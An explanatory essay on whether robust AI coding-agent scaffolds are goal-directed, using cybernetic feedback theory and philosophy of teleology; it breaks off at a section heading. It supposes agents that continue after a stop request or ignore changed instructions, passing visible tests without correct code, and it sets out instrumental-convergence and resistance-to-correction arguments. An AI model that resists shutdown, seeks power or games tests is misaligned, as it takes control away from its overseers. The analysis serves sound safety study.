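# When feedback-driven stability in AI agent scaffolds amounts to goal-directedness

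## Agent scaffolds and the question of goals

An agent scaffold is a program that gives a language model tools, memory and repeated turns. A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. The scaffold treats some of that output as commands, runs them on a computer, adds the results to the next input and calls the model again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are products of this kind for programming.

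Agents built this way often reach the required result despite setbacks. They retry failed commands, find missing files, and switch methods. We could call this robustness, or we could say that the agent is pursuing a goal. Philosophers and control researchers have argued since the 1940s about when it is right to say that a machine pursues a goal. The answer matters in practice because two prominent arguments about the danger of advanced AI assume that it pursues goals.

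### The parts of a scaffold, and one cycle

The parts are easiest to see in a small agent such as Ark, a coding agent built for teaching and research and described in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026). Ark has 1,471 lines of code, 18 of which form its central loop. Valente found the same basic loop in Codex and in OpenCode, a popular open-source agent.

Suppose a programmer gives such an agent a project with a failing test suite and tells it to make the failing tests pass. A test suite is a set of small programs, each of which runs part of the project and reports whether the result is right.

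Ark begins by assembling the context, which is all the text the model will receive. It has to do this before every call because language models are stateless, meaning they keep nothing from one call to the next. The context starts with the system prompt, 33 lines of standing instructions that describe the model's role, the available tools and the required reply format. It then gives the programmer's task, any project notes, a summary of the files and searches so far, and a record of the last four steps.

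The model's reply contains a short piece of reasoning, the name of one tool and the input for that tool. Ark has five tools: list the files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish. Ark first checks the form of the reply. If it is wrong, Ark requests one correction, and stops with an error if that fails too. If the form is right and the reply names the test tool, Ark runs the tests on a copy of the project and writes the output into its memory. It then assembles a new context that includes the report of what failed, and the model's next reply may name the file where the failure arose.

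The loop repeats until the model's reply names the finish tool and supplies a patch, a list of exact changes to the files. Ark checks that the patch fits, shows it to the programmer and applies it if the programmer approves. If the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds first, the run ends in an error.

Larger agents differ in how they run and when they stop. SuperCoder, the agent studied in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), can edit files and run commands at any turn, so it can try a repair, get the failure report and try another within one run. The run ends when a reply contains no tool request, when the agent reaches its turn limit, or after 30 minutes. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy based on the source code of coding agents, also distinguishes agents by whether they keep a memory between runs and how they shorten an overlong context.

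A programmer can wrap this inner cycle in a second program, a retry loop, which runs the model again until a fixed check passes or a budget runs out. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, insists on distinguishing the two because the inner cycle comes with the product, while a person writes the outer loop for a particular job. According to Macedo, a well-made outer loop has a trigger, a goal, a way to verify the work, a stopping rule and a memory on disk. It also has named end states (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, exhausted), so that running out of budget never counts as success. Of the fifty published loops Macedo examined, 74 percent had named end states.

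How long agents work alone depends heavily on the outer program. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put the median Claude Code turn, from the start of work until the agent stops or someone interrupts it, at about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. But *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, November 2026) described a night on which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. One session acted as manager, approving plans, starting a fresh agent for each feature, sending the work through two automated reviewers and merging it. The model was active for only 26 percent of the 14.6 hours.

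The length of a run is a poor guide to its difficulty when so much of the time is spent waiting. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figure that its agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

### Robustness, goal-directedness and five events

Robustness is the tendency of an outcome to survive disturbances, whatever produces that tendency. A disturbance is anything outside the system that would change the outcome if nothing compensated for it. A file with copies on three disks is robust in this sense because it survives if one disk fails, though we wouldn't say the disks were trying to save it.

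A system is goal-directed if it behaves as it does *because* the behaviour tends to bring about a certain end. A falcon turns when its prey turns, and it seems natural to explain the turn by the catch it makes more likely. Theories disagree about how much the word "because" requires. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes a family of theories on which it requires very little. On these theories, a system is directed at an outcome if it reaches that outcome from various starting points and compensates for disturbances along the way, so a heat-seeking missile qualifies along with the falcon. Sufficiently rich robustness is then the same thing as goal-directedness. Stricter accounts require more, for instance that something inside the system represents the end.

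The coding agent gives the two descriptions something to disagree about. While it works on the failing tests, five things happen:

1. The command that runs the tests crashes.
2. A colleague moves a file that the agent needs.
3. The agent's approach turns out to be impossible: it depends on a newer version of some library, and another part of the project works only with the old one.
4. The programmer changes the instruction. The company is dropping the feature under test, so the agent should delete the feature instead of repairing it.
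5. The programmer asks the agent to stop, with some tests still failing.

| Event | A merely robust system | A system that pursues a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool error | A fixed rule runs the command again | Runs it again, because the repair depends on the test report |
| Moved file | A fixed rule searches for the file's name | Searches, because the repair depends on the file |
| Impossible approach | After a set number of failures, takes the next method on a list | Changes method, because the old one no longer leads to the end |
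| Changed instruction | The new text replaces the old and the work follows it | Deletes the feature if its goal is to do what the programmer asks; may keep repairing if its goal is passing tests |
| Request to stop | Stops if the signal reaches the right part of the program; otherwise runs on | Stops if its goal is to do what the programmer asks; has a reason to continue if its goal is passing tests |

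For the first three events, the two columns describe the same behavior and differ only in how they explain it. The behavior matches because in all three the instruction stays in force, the check stays the same, and passing tests remain the desired result, so nearly any account of what drives the agent predicts that it will keep working toward passing tests.

Fixed rules can also produce much of this stability. In Ark, for example, the model sometimes supplies a patch whose changes are correct but whose header gives the wrong number of lines, so the patch fails to apply. Ark then recounts the lines and rewrites the header, which corrects the error and rescues the outcome using only arithmetic. Much of what a model does about a crashed command or a moved file could likewise be habit, since both are common in programming and appear often in its training text.

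Changing methods when an approach proves impossible is somewhat stronger evidence of a goal, since the system has to give up a whole way of working. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby explained such changes by a second, slower feedback loop that acts when the first keeps failing. Still, a program with a list of methods and a failure counter would make the same switch.

Even someone convinced that the agent has a goal may be unable to tell from its behavior which goal it has. Tugby borrows an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching is as consistent with the cat being after a bird as with its being after a mouse. Similarly, the coding agent's behavior fits "make the tests pass", "make the program correct" and "do what the programmer asks", because all three call for the same edits for most of the run.

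An agent can pass the visible tests without writing a correct program, as one of Ark's two failures in a trial of ten tasks shows. The task was to make a small shop program reject orders without a customer or products. Ark's patch passed every visible test, but when a hidden test used a customer record with no identification field, the program raised the wrong kind of error. This result doesn't settle whether Ark was aiming only to pass the visible tests, because a sincere attempt at a correct program that fell a little short would have produced the same patch.

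Changing the instruction or asking the agent to stop provides better evidence, because each changes what the agent is asked to do without changing the obstacles. If the agent keeps repairing a feature that the programmer has told it to delete, "do what the programmer asks" poorly describes its behavior. Compliance is harder to interpret, because it fits both a system whose goal is to follow instructions and a system with no goal, in which the latest text determines the next step.

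Continuing after a request to stop is also ambiguous evidence of goal-directedness, even though it looks sinister. A retry loop that treats every unfinished run as a failure will restart the agent after the programmer halts it, even if nothing in the program represents the stop as a threat.

Both events happen in ordinary use. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of Claude Code interrupted about 9 percent of turns. Claude classified about 5 percent of interruptions as changing the requirements mid-task and 32 percent as supplying missing technical context or corrections.

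### What would have the goal

So far "the agent" has meant several things at once. If something here is trying to pass the tests, it could be the model, the running loop, or the whole system, including its retry program.

The language model is the obvious candidate for what has the goal, because its output determines the agent's choices. In Ark, Codex and OpenCode, the model's reply determines which tool runs next. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in terms of control engineering, with the model as the regulator, the part that turns information about the present state into a corrective action. But the model keeps nothing between calls. It receives the instruction about the tests as text, and the same model can serve another programmer with a different task. A goal of the model's own would have to be something more lasting, produced by training,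 such as a disposition to follow instructions.

The running loop is the model together with its context, tools and memory for the length of one run. Here the instruction does persist. Ark drops all but the last four steps from the detailed history it sends, but it includes the task description in every request. The goal therefore stays steady over a run partly because a few lines of code copy a text file into each request. Wang and colleagues treat the context as the state of the system and the tool results as its feedback. They also warn of "feedback blindness". In this condition the model repeats its earlier plan as if no result had come back, so the loop keeps running without correcting anything.

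The whole system includes the retry loop and its check. The purest example in Macedo's paper is what programmers call the Ralph loop. A short script repeatedly gives the model the same prompt, each time with an empty context, and only the files on disk persist between runs. No single run needs to last long enough to finish the job, but the project may still move toward passing tests. If anything has that goal, it is the combination of script, model and files.

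The theorists Tugby describes would reject the objection that the goal is merely the programmer's. They hold that a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient to determine what a machine is directed at, since a weapon may home in on people its designer never meant to harm. Similarly, a retry loop with a badly written check drives the project toward whatever the check measures, which may not be what the programmer intended.

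The choice between these candidates matters for the two arguments about risk. According to the argument from instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation or gaining power. Capable agents would therefore tend to seek power even if nobody gave them that goal.

According to the argument from resistance to correction, an agent pursuing a goal will usually achieve less of it if people switch the agent off or give it a different goal. The agent therefore has a reason to resist them, and a more capable agent can resist more effectively.

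Both arguments require something that has a goal and chooses means to achieve it, and robustness alone does not meet that requirement. A script that reruns a test command a thousand times is persistent, but it cannot work out that more computing power or a disabled off switch would help. The model inside the script might, so where the goal is located matters as much as whether it exists. If the goal lasts only as long as a run, ending the run ends it. If it belongs to the whole system, the programmer must also deal with the retry loop, and can change the goal by rewriting the check. If training put the goal into the model, it would survive these measures and reappear in the next scaffold that used the same model.

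## Correcting errors by negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed testing whether a machine pursues a goal by asking whether its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow spent part of the war working on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between a current state and an intended one. Engineers had built such systems since the steam-engine governors of the nineteenth century. Wiener and Bigelow, with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, extended the idea to animals and people.

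If correcting errors by negative feedback is enough to make a system goal-directed, then a coding agent that reads a test report and fixes what failed already has a goal, and we can know this without looking inside the model.

### The 1943 classes of behavior

Rosenblueth and colleagues analyzed machines and animals only by their inputs and outputs, ignoring wiring and anatomy. They defined an object's input as any outside event that changes it, and its output as any change it makes in its surroundings.

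On this basis they divided behavior into ever narrower classes. Behavior is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise, like the flight of a thrown stone. Active behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo has such a final condition, contact with the ship. A clock was made for a purpose, but its hands keep turning without reaching a final condition.

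The next division depends on feedback, which engineers used in two senses. In the broad sense, feedback occurs whenever some of a machine's output returns as input, as in an amplifier that adds part of its own signal to the incoming one. That kind of feedback is positive because it strengthens the signal, and it doesn't correct errors. In the narrow sense, feedback means that the machine's current error relative to a goal controls its behavior. This is negative feedback, because the returning signal limits output that would otherwise overshoot the goal.

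Rosenblueth and colleagues restricted the word "teleological" to purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback. The word had a bad reputation because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. A torpedo guided by negative feedback turns in response to the signal it is receiving at that moment, so explaining its behavior doesn't require a future cause.

Their classes of active behavior have rough counterparts in programming:

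| Class of active behavior | Example from 1943 | Counterpart in programming |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeless | A roulette wheel | A program that makes random edits |
| Purposeful, without feedback during the act | A snake striking at a frog | A script that runs ten fixed commands |
| Purposeful, with feedback, not predictive | An amoeba following a source | An agent that edits whatever the last report named |
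| Purposeful, with feedback, predictive | A cat running to where the mouse will be | An agent that works out which tests an edit would break before making it |

The snake's strike at a frog is hard to classify. The paper has a class of purposeful behavior without feedback, but it also states that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signals from the goal are necessary "at some time". This most likely means that the sight of the frog has to start and aim the strike. After that the snake moves too fast for any further signal to alter its course, so it misses if the frog jumps. The signal has a much weaker role here than in the torpedo, and is hardly negative feedback in the strict sense.

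A system with continuous feedback can also keep correcting its errors and never reach its goal. A machine that chases a moving light may turn too far, get a stronger signal from the other side, turn back even further, and swing more and more widely until it loses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When asked to lift a glass of water to the mouth, such a patient makes larger and larger swings until the water spills.

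### The simplest loop

Two equations describe the simplest case:

y = u + d

u = K(r − y)

Here y is the controlled variable, which the system measures. The system contributes one part of y, u, and the disturbance contributes the other, d. The system compares y with the reference value r, and the error is r − y. The gain, K, is the amount of correction the system makes per unit of error.

Putting the second equation into the first gives y = K(r − y) + d. Collecting the terms in y gives

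y = (Kr + d) / (1 + K)

and when r = 0 this becomes y = d/(1 + K).

For example, a heated room's temperature can be measured in degrees above or below the setting, so that r = 0. On a cold night the room would settle ten degrees too low without heating, so d = −10. Suppose the heater has a gain of 9. (A household thermostat usually turns the furnace fully on or off, but a heater with graded output makes the arithmetic easier.) Then y = −10/10 = −1. The heater makes up nine of the ten degrees, and the room settles one degree below the setting, which is a tenth of the disturbance.

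Raising the gain K to 99 would leave only a hundredth of the uncorrected error. No gain removes the error completely in this simple loop, because the error drives the heater. If the room were exactly at its setting, u would be zero and the room would start to cool.

The calculation assumes that the loop settles down, but it may not. Suppose the device, which can cool as well as heat, always acts on the previous hour's reading and applies the whole correction at once. In the first hour the reading shows no error, so the device does nothing and the room drops to −10. The device then adds 90 degrees, which puts the room at 80. The next correction is −720, which takes the room to −730. No real room would do this, but the arithmetic is the same as for the spilled glass of water. Making only a small part of the correction at each step prevents these growing swings.

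The calculation doesn't depend on where the reference value r comes from. The room ends at the same temperature whether a householder sets r with a dial, a factory builds it into the circuit, or another machine supplies it. The loop also does nothing to preserve its old reference value. If someone turns the dial up five degrees, the room moves from −1 to (45 − 10)/10 = 3.5. The heater drives the room away from the old temperature by the same mechanism that used to keep it there.

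### The loop in a coding agent

For the coding agent from the previous section, the measured quantity is the number of failing tests in the latest report, and the reference value is zero. The agent's edits contribute u. The original bugs, and anything colleagues break in the meantime, contribute d.

The reference value appears in the programmer's instruction and in the retry loop's check, if there is one. The two versions can differ when the check is badly written.

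K is harder to find. In a heating system, the wiring makes the heater produce more heat when the room is cold. In a coding agent, the error comes back as text, and the scaffold doesn't determine how strongly the model responds to it or in which direction. Suppose ten tests would fail if the agent did nothing. With K = 9, the formula gives one failure, and with K = 0, it gives ten. With K = −0.5, where the agent's response adds failures, it gives 10/0.5 = 20. These numbers are only illustrative, because no single gain describes how a model reacts to every error message, but all three cases occur in practice.

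Every scaffold supplies feedback in the broad sense, because it puts the output of each command into the next request, but it can't supply feedback in the narrow sense by itself. In a case of feedback blindness, for example, a model might carry on as if it had read a file that doesn't exist. A diagram of the program would still show a loop, but K would be zero for that error.

A crashed test command removes the agent's measurement of the error without changing the program. A heating system with a broken thermometer keeps acting on the false reading. An agent that notices the crash and repairs the command restores its own means of measuring the error, which a simple feedback loop cannot do.

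A retry loop can reach passing tests without correcting any errors. Suppose each fresh run has a one-in-five chance of success and makes no use of earlier failures. The chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The loop is robust, but an error affects only the decision to run again. To find out whether such a system corrects its errors, we'd have to check whether its tenth run is more likely to succeed than its first.

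### How well language models correct themselves

Whether a model responds to an error depends partly on where the error appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) took questions with wrong answers, the simplest being that 1 + 1 is 3, and placed each wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The error and its context were otherwise the same. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply has the necessary knowledge but does not use it.

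Tsui expressed the difference as a "blind spot", which is one minus the ratio of a model's success rate on its own errors to its success rate on the user's errors. A model that corrected 80 percent of the user's errors and 40 percent of its own would have a blind spot of 50 percent. The average over 14 open-source models was 64.5 percent, on problems that ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. None of these were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent.

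Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. The word contains no information about what is wrong, so lack of information can't explain most of the failures. Tsui traced them to training data, because writers in the usual collections of example conversations hardly ever catch their own mistakes midway. Further training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76 percent. In terms of the feedback loop, this changed the gain without changing the error.

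These figures probably overstate the problem for current agents. The models are old, and Tsui found that the training data for reasoning models contains far more self-correction. Tsui also did not test tool results, such as a report from a program that has checked the work. The wrong answers that came from outside the model's reply were in user messages.

That difference seems to matter most for a model's real mistakes, as opposed to planted ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as if they came from an outside source. The models then caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Presenting an error as external helps little if the model lacks the knowledge to recognize it. A failing test gives the model a new fact about the program, which rereading its own work might never have revealed.

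Outside checks may become more important as models improve. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li (2026) that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger models, whose errors are deeper. This doesn't mean weaker models are more reliable overall. A strong model makes fewer easy mistakes, so those it does make are harder to spot without help.

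### Does the definition admit too much?

Philosophers soon attacked the 1943 proposal. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, complained that its basic terms were too loose. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted any change of an object with respect to its surroundings as behavior. Taylor pointed out that a still object would then be behaving whenever things moved around it. Rosenblueth and colleagues also defined a goal in terms of a "correlation" without explaining the word. In the ordinary sense, any two things in some mutual relation are correlated, so a boulder that rolls into a valley is correlated with the valley floor.

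The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's critique along with Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. In the reply, they were willing to widen the purposeful class further to include passive things such as a compass needle. With a class that wide, the requirement of negative feedback has to be almost the only test that separates goal-directed systems from other things. It does exclude the boulder, which has no reference value and uses no energy of its own to reduce an error.

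Taylor also worried that if behavior is purposeful when someone may interpret it as directed to a goal, the goal may belong to the interpretation and not to the machine. If a torpedo steers by engine noise, one observer may call the ship its goal and another the noise. Seeing it follow a decoy that makes the same noise would favor the second description, so the choice isn't wholly arbitrary, but someone has to think of the alternatives first. Taylor preferred to tie purpose to desire and belief, which fits ordinary usage better, but we would then have to find out whether a machine has either.

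### Seeking what isn't there

Rosenblueth and colleagues held that goal-directed behavior requires signals from the goal. But people have searched for the Holy Grail, which as far as anyone knows does not exist and so cannot be a source of signals. Scheffler's cat waiting at an empty mousehole raises the same problem, since it may well be after a mouse even though no mouse is affecting it.

Tugby shows how hard it is to define what it is for a cat to wait for a mouse by saying that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared. The cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, so by the same reasoning it is crouching there to get cream. Or suppose the owner would put down some salmon at the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then leave the mouse alone, but it could still be waiting for a mouse now.

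A better answer is that the signal need not come from the goal. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that organisms start and stop their actions in response to markers, physical signs that reliably accompany the condition that matters. For example, blood platelets can't detect an injury as such, but they respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury exposes them to. Because a marker can be present without the condition, organisms make mistakes and mimics can fool them. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* similarly treats a person's search for lost car keys as guided by past experience and not by a future event.

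The equations fit this answer well. The controller receives the present state, y, as feedback and already has r. Someone seeking the Grail can compare each cup with a description and reject it if it doesn't match. Similarly, the coding agent can compare a report of failures with the instruction to make every test pass, even though no passing report exists yet. A passing report is only a sign that the program works. Ark's patch passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, so that sign was present even though the program didn't work correctly.

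This answer weakens the original proposal. If the goal is a stored reference value, someone who watches only input and output may be unable to identify it when the search fails. They would have to look inside the system, which the 1943 method excluded. Tugby adds that simple systems may have nothing inside that literally represents a goal.

### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the early 1950s that feedback is at most necessary for purpose, never sufficient. If a human pilot inside a torpedo steers it toward a ship, the purpose belongs to the pilot, and the torpedo is an instrument. If a regulator that steers equally well replaces the pilot, the regulator has no stake in the result. Jonas saw no reason to think that the torpedo as a whole now had a purpose, even though it still served one. Animals are different because they must keep taking in food or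 cease to exist, so some outcomes matter to them.

Some theorists of biology accept the contrast but deny that it rules out a mechanical explanation of purpose. In their view, an organism has purposes of its own because its parts and processes continually sustain one another. Neither a torpedo nor the coding agent is organized this way. The agent's repairs don't maintain the model or the scaffold, and neither decays if the tests keep failing.

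Jonas's condition is reasonable if the question is whether anything can be good or bad for the agent. But the ship's captain wants to know whether the torpedo will turn when the ship turns, and Jonas and Wiener would have made the same prediction about that. The two risk arguments are closer to the captain's question because they concern what a system will do, so it isn't enough to object that the purpose was originally the programmer's.

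### When a loop is really there

Taylor, Scheffler and others attacked the use of "teleological" and the method of examining systems only from the outside. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, noticed that both critics and defenders had accepted "feedback" more or less on intuition.

The equations show why intuition isn't enough to identify feedback. If a thin shelf has a sensor that measures its sag and a motor that pushes it back up with a gain of 9, it sags a tenth as far under a load as it would without them. A thicker shelf that is ten times as stiff sags by the same amount with no sensor or motor. Someone who looks only at loads and sags can't tell the two shelves apart. A physicist could also describe the thick shelf's resistance to bending as a restoring force proportional to its distance from level, which has the same form as K(r − y). A ball in a bowl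 can be described the same way.

The obvious remedy is to break the loop. If we cut the wire from the sensor, the thin shelf sags ten times as far and the thick one stays where it was. This test also goes beyond input and output, because we have to identify a separate path that carries the measurement. The experiment is easy to run on a coding agent, where that path is a piece of text. A researcher can replace the latest test report with an old one and see what the agent edits next. If it goes back to repairing a failure it has already fixed, the report was determining its edits. If it makes the same edit whatever the report contains, the scaffold has feedback only in the broad sense.

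### What error correction excludes

A script that runs ten commands in order, whatever each one returns, does not correct its errors. Neither does a model that keeps to its first plan despite repeated failure reports. Either may finish the job when conditions are favorable, and an observer could mistake it for a system pursuing that result. Requiring negative feedback excludes both cases, provided we check whether errors change what the system does next.

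A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the furnace to reduce the difference. Its behavior is teleological by the 1943 definition, which Rosenblueth and colleagues did not intend to exclude machines. Anyone who finds this result absurd has to specify what else a goal requires.

One possible mark of goal-directedness is a choice of means. A thermostat can warm the room only through the furnace, so if the furnace breaks down, it keeps signaling the furnace even when there is an electric heater in the room. A coding agent whose usual test command is broken can look for another way to run the tests.

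## Reaching the same end by different routes

A coding agent that can't run its tests the usual way may install a missing package, call the test program directly, or write a short script that checks the same behavior. This ability to reach the same end state from different starting states and by different routes is called equifinality. Philosophers call a nearly equivalent property plasticity, and several have made it half of their definition of goal-directedness.

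### Sea urchins and open systems

The biologist Hans Driesch found that a normal sea urchin can develop from a whole egg, from either half of a divided egg, or from two fused eggs. He thought this contradicted the laws of physics, and concluded that a soul-like factor must guide development with foresight of the finished animal. Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, argued that ordinary chemistry leads different starting points to the same result if the system is open, meaning it exchanges matter with its surroundings.

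The simplest case is a vessel that a substance enters at a steady rate and leaves in proportion to how much is there:

dQ/dt = E − kQ

Q is the amount in the vessel, E is the inflow, and k is the rate of outflow per unit of substance present. If Q₀ is the amount at the start, the solution is

Q = E/k + (Q₀ − E/k)e^(−kt)

The second term shrinks toward zero, and so does the effect of the starting amount. Suppose E is 10 grams a minute and k is 0.5 per minute, so that E/k is 20 grams. After ten minutes, a vessel that started empty holds 19.9 grams, and one that started with 100 grams holds 20.5. A sealed vessel can't behave this way in every respect, because its total mass always stays at its starting value.

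We can also write the right-hand side as k(E/k − Q), which makes the final amount, E/k, seem to pull Q toward itself. Von Bertalanffy noticed the same thing in a formula for animal growth, where an animal's present length seems to depend on the length it will finally reach. In both cases the appearance comes from the algebra, since only the present inflow and outflow (or, in the animal, the building up and breaking down of tissue) cause the change. The rewritten equation also has the form of the correction K(r − y) from the previous section, though nothing in the vessel measures Q or stores a reference value.

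That is why Von Bertalanffy kept equifinality apart from feedback. Feedback needs a fixed arrangement of parts: a receptor, a center that combines the incoming messages, and an effector that acts on them. The vessel has no such parts. In Von Bertalanffy's view, an embryo regulates itself mainly through many processes interacting at once, and feedback devices come later, both in the individual's development and in evolution. They make the organism more efficient but reduce its ability to rebuild itself from fragments. Drack and Pouvreau (2015), in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, relate the contrast to the two schools' origins, which were basic science for Von Bertalanffy and technology for cybernetics.

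Von Bertalanffy's list of the kinds of finality has separate entries for equifinality, feedback, and "true finality or purposiveness", in which foresight of the goal determines the behavior. Equifinality was a way of explaining embryonic development without appealing to purpose, so it would be odd to treat it by itself as proof of purpose in a program.

Von Bertalanffy also held that machines follow a fixed pathway, so different starts lead to different ends. A script that runs ten commands in order fits this description, but a coding agent does not. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web dictionary entry *Equifinality*, computer models have blurred the distinction. The formal definition still suits the agent well, because it lets a system be equifinal in some quantities and not others. Two runs on the same project may produce quite different programs that both pass the tests, in which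 case the agent is equifinal in the test results but not in the code.

### Plasticity and persistence

Three philosophers and theorists of biology developed similar ideas in the mid-twentieth century. Richard Braithwaite proposed that goal-directed behavior reaches its goal under a variety of circumstances, and called this plasticity. Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* still bases a definition of teleology on Braithwaite's 1947 version. Gerd Sommerhoff required that a system modify its behavior to suit its target, and framed this requirement in terms of what would have happened in other circumstances. An agent that finds a moved file in one folder meets the requirement only if it would also have found the file in another. Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with a second property, persistence.

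Tugby calls a system plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves the outcome "from different starting positions or via alternative causal paths". The system is persistent if it compensates for disturbances within some range to stay on course. The coding agent shows plasticity if it repairs the project whether three or thirty tests fail at the start. It shows persistence if a colleague moves a file halfway through the work and the agent finds it and carries on. A file with copies on three disks has neither property in the full sense, because nothing compensates for the loss of a copy.

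Nagel's favorite example was the proportion of water in human blood, which the kidneys and muscles together keep near 90 percent. When it rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

The definition of plasticity is broad because it requires only alternative starting points or alternative paths. A thermostat counts as plastic because it can start from any temperature in its range, even though it always uses the furnace. Requiring both would exclude the thermostat and keep the agent that finds another way to run its tests. But the definition would then depend on how we count paths, and even an object with almost no parts can take many different paths.

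### The ball in the bowl

A ball released anywhere on the inside of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it returns there if someone nudges it. Hardly anyone would say that the ball wants to be at the bottom, even though it is plastic (it reaches the same end from many starting points and by many paths) and persistent (it recovers from disturbances).

Nagel rejected calling the ball goal-directed because the term would then apply to nearly every process that settles down, and would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, rejects the view that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up, because undiscovered animals have goals that interest nobody, and caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal.

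Nagel's solution was to add a third condition, orthogonality, which *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) attributes to Sommerhoff. The variables that govern the behavior must be independent, meaning that any value of one is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others at the same moment. The ball fails this test because its distance from the bottom, together with the shape of the bowl and the law of gravity, determines the force that pushes it back.

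A steam engine with a governor passes this test. The governor is a pair of weighted arms that swing outward as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve. If we disconnect the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. The two vary together only because someone connected them, not because a law of nature links them.

The condition turns out to be hard to state exactly. Bedau tries six readings of it and finds a difficulty with each:

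| What the reading requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the end state | It admits a steel pendulum with a magnet under it |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | It excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately |
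| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | It excludes most real cases, because a working system balances one against the other |
| They would be independent but for a balance that the system itself brings about | It admits the ball, because smashing the bowl also ends the balance |
| The causal link from disturbance to restoration is not simple and direct | It admits a pendulum whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

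The fifth reading is closest to Nagel's final position, and the objection to it seems weaker than the others. When we unhitch the governor, the arms can still swing and the engine still turns, so both quantities still exist but no longer vary together. Smashing the bowl, by contrast, leaves no restoring force to vary. The governor differs from the bowl in having a connection that we can remove while leaving the parts on either side intact. The previous section used the same feature to distinguish a shelf with a sensor and a motor from one that is merely stiff.

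A scaffold passes this version easily. We can disconnect the model from the test results by having the scaffold supply yesterday's report every time. The model could then make any edit whatever state the project is in, because only the scaffold's code made the edits depend on the tests.

But nearly all software passes the orthogonality test for the same reason. When Ark recounts the lines in a patch and corrects the header, a few lines of code connect the count to the header, and without them the header could contain any number. A retry loop also passes, because only an instruction in a script connects the failed check to the decision to run again. Orthogonality therefore separates programs from marbles, but it doesn't separate a program that pursues a goal from one that follows a fixed rule, which is the distinction we need for agents.

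Bedau proposes that the ball lacks goal-directedness at least partly because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value. If an animal had a marble and a bowl inside its head as an organ of balance, the marble's return would be good for the animal, and the organ would belong to a goal-directed system even though its mechanics were the same. By this standard, a coding agent is goal-directed when its repairs benefit a programmer, as a steam governor is when it benefits the people who use the engine. The proposal captures something about biology, but for the risk arguments it has the same drawback as Jonas's condition, because two agents could behave identically while only one of them benefited anybody.

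### Goals that nothing can reach

The ball shows that Nagel's first two conditions count too many things as goal-directed, and the philosopher Douglas Ehring argued that the theory also excludes some things that are. Nagel required a goal-directed system to be able to adjust its parts into a combination that achieves the goal. No such combination exists for an impossible goal, so the theory implies that nobody could ever have tried to build a perpetual-motion machine, although people have.

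The same thing can happen to a coding agent. Suppose one test requires an empty order to cost nothing and another requires it to cost five dollars, so no program can pass both. An agent might rewrite the pricing code all night, reading every test report and trying something new after each one. It would show no plasticity with respect to a passing test suite, because it can't reach one from any starting point. On Nagel's account, it isn't trying to make the tests pass, though it seems to be.

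In a second example from Ehring, which Tugby discusses, a bird of prey regularly misses its aim and wounds animals it is trying to kill. If a system's goal is the end it reliably reaches, the bird's goal is to wound. By the same reasoning, an agent that always leaves one hard test failing would have the goal of passing all the tests but one.

The obvious repair is to say that a system is directed at whatever it would reach if no obstacle stood in the way. As Tugby points out, we then need to say what counts as an obstacle. Nobody could list every possible one. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the definition is empty, because everything would reach any given outcome unless something prevented it. The contradictory tests raise a further problem, because removing the obstacle would mean deleting one of the tests, which would change the goal.

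### Flint's optimizing systems

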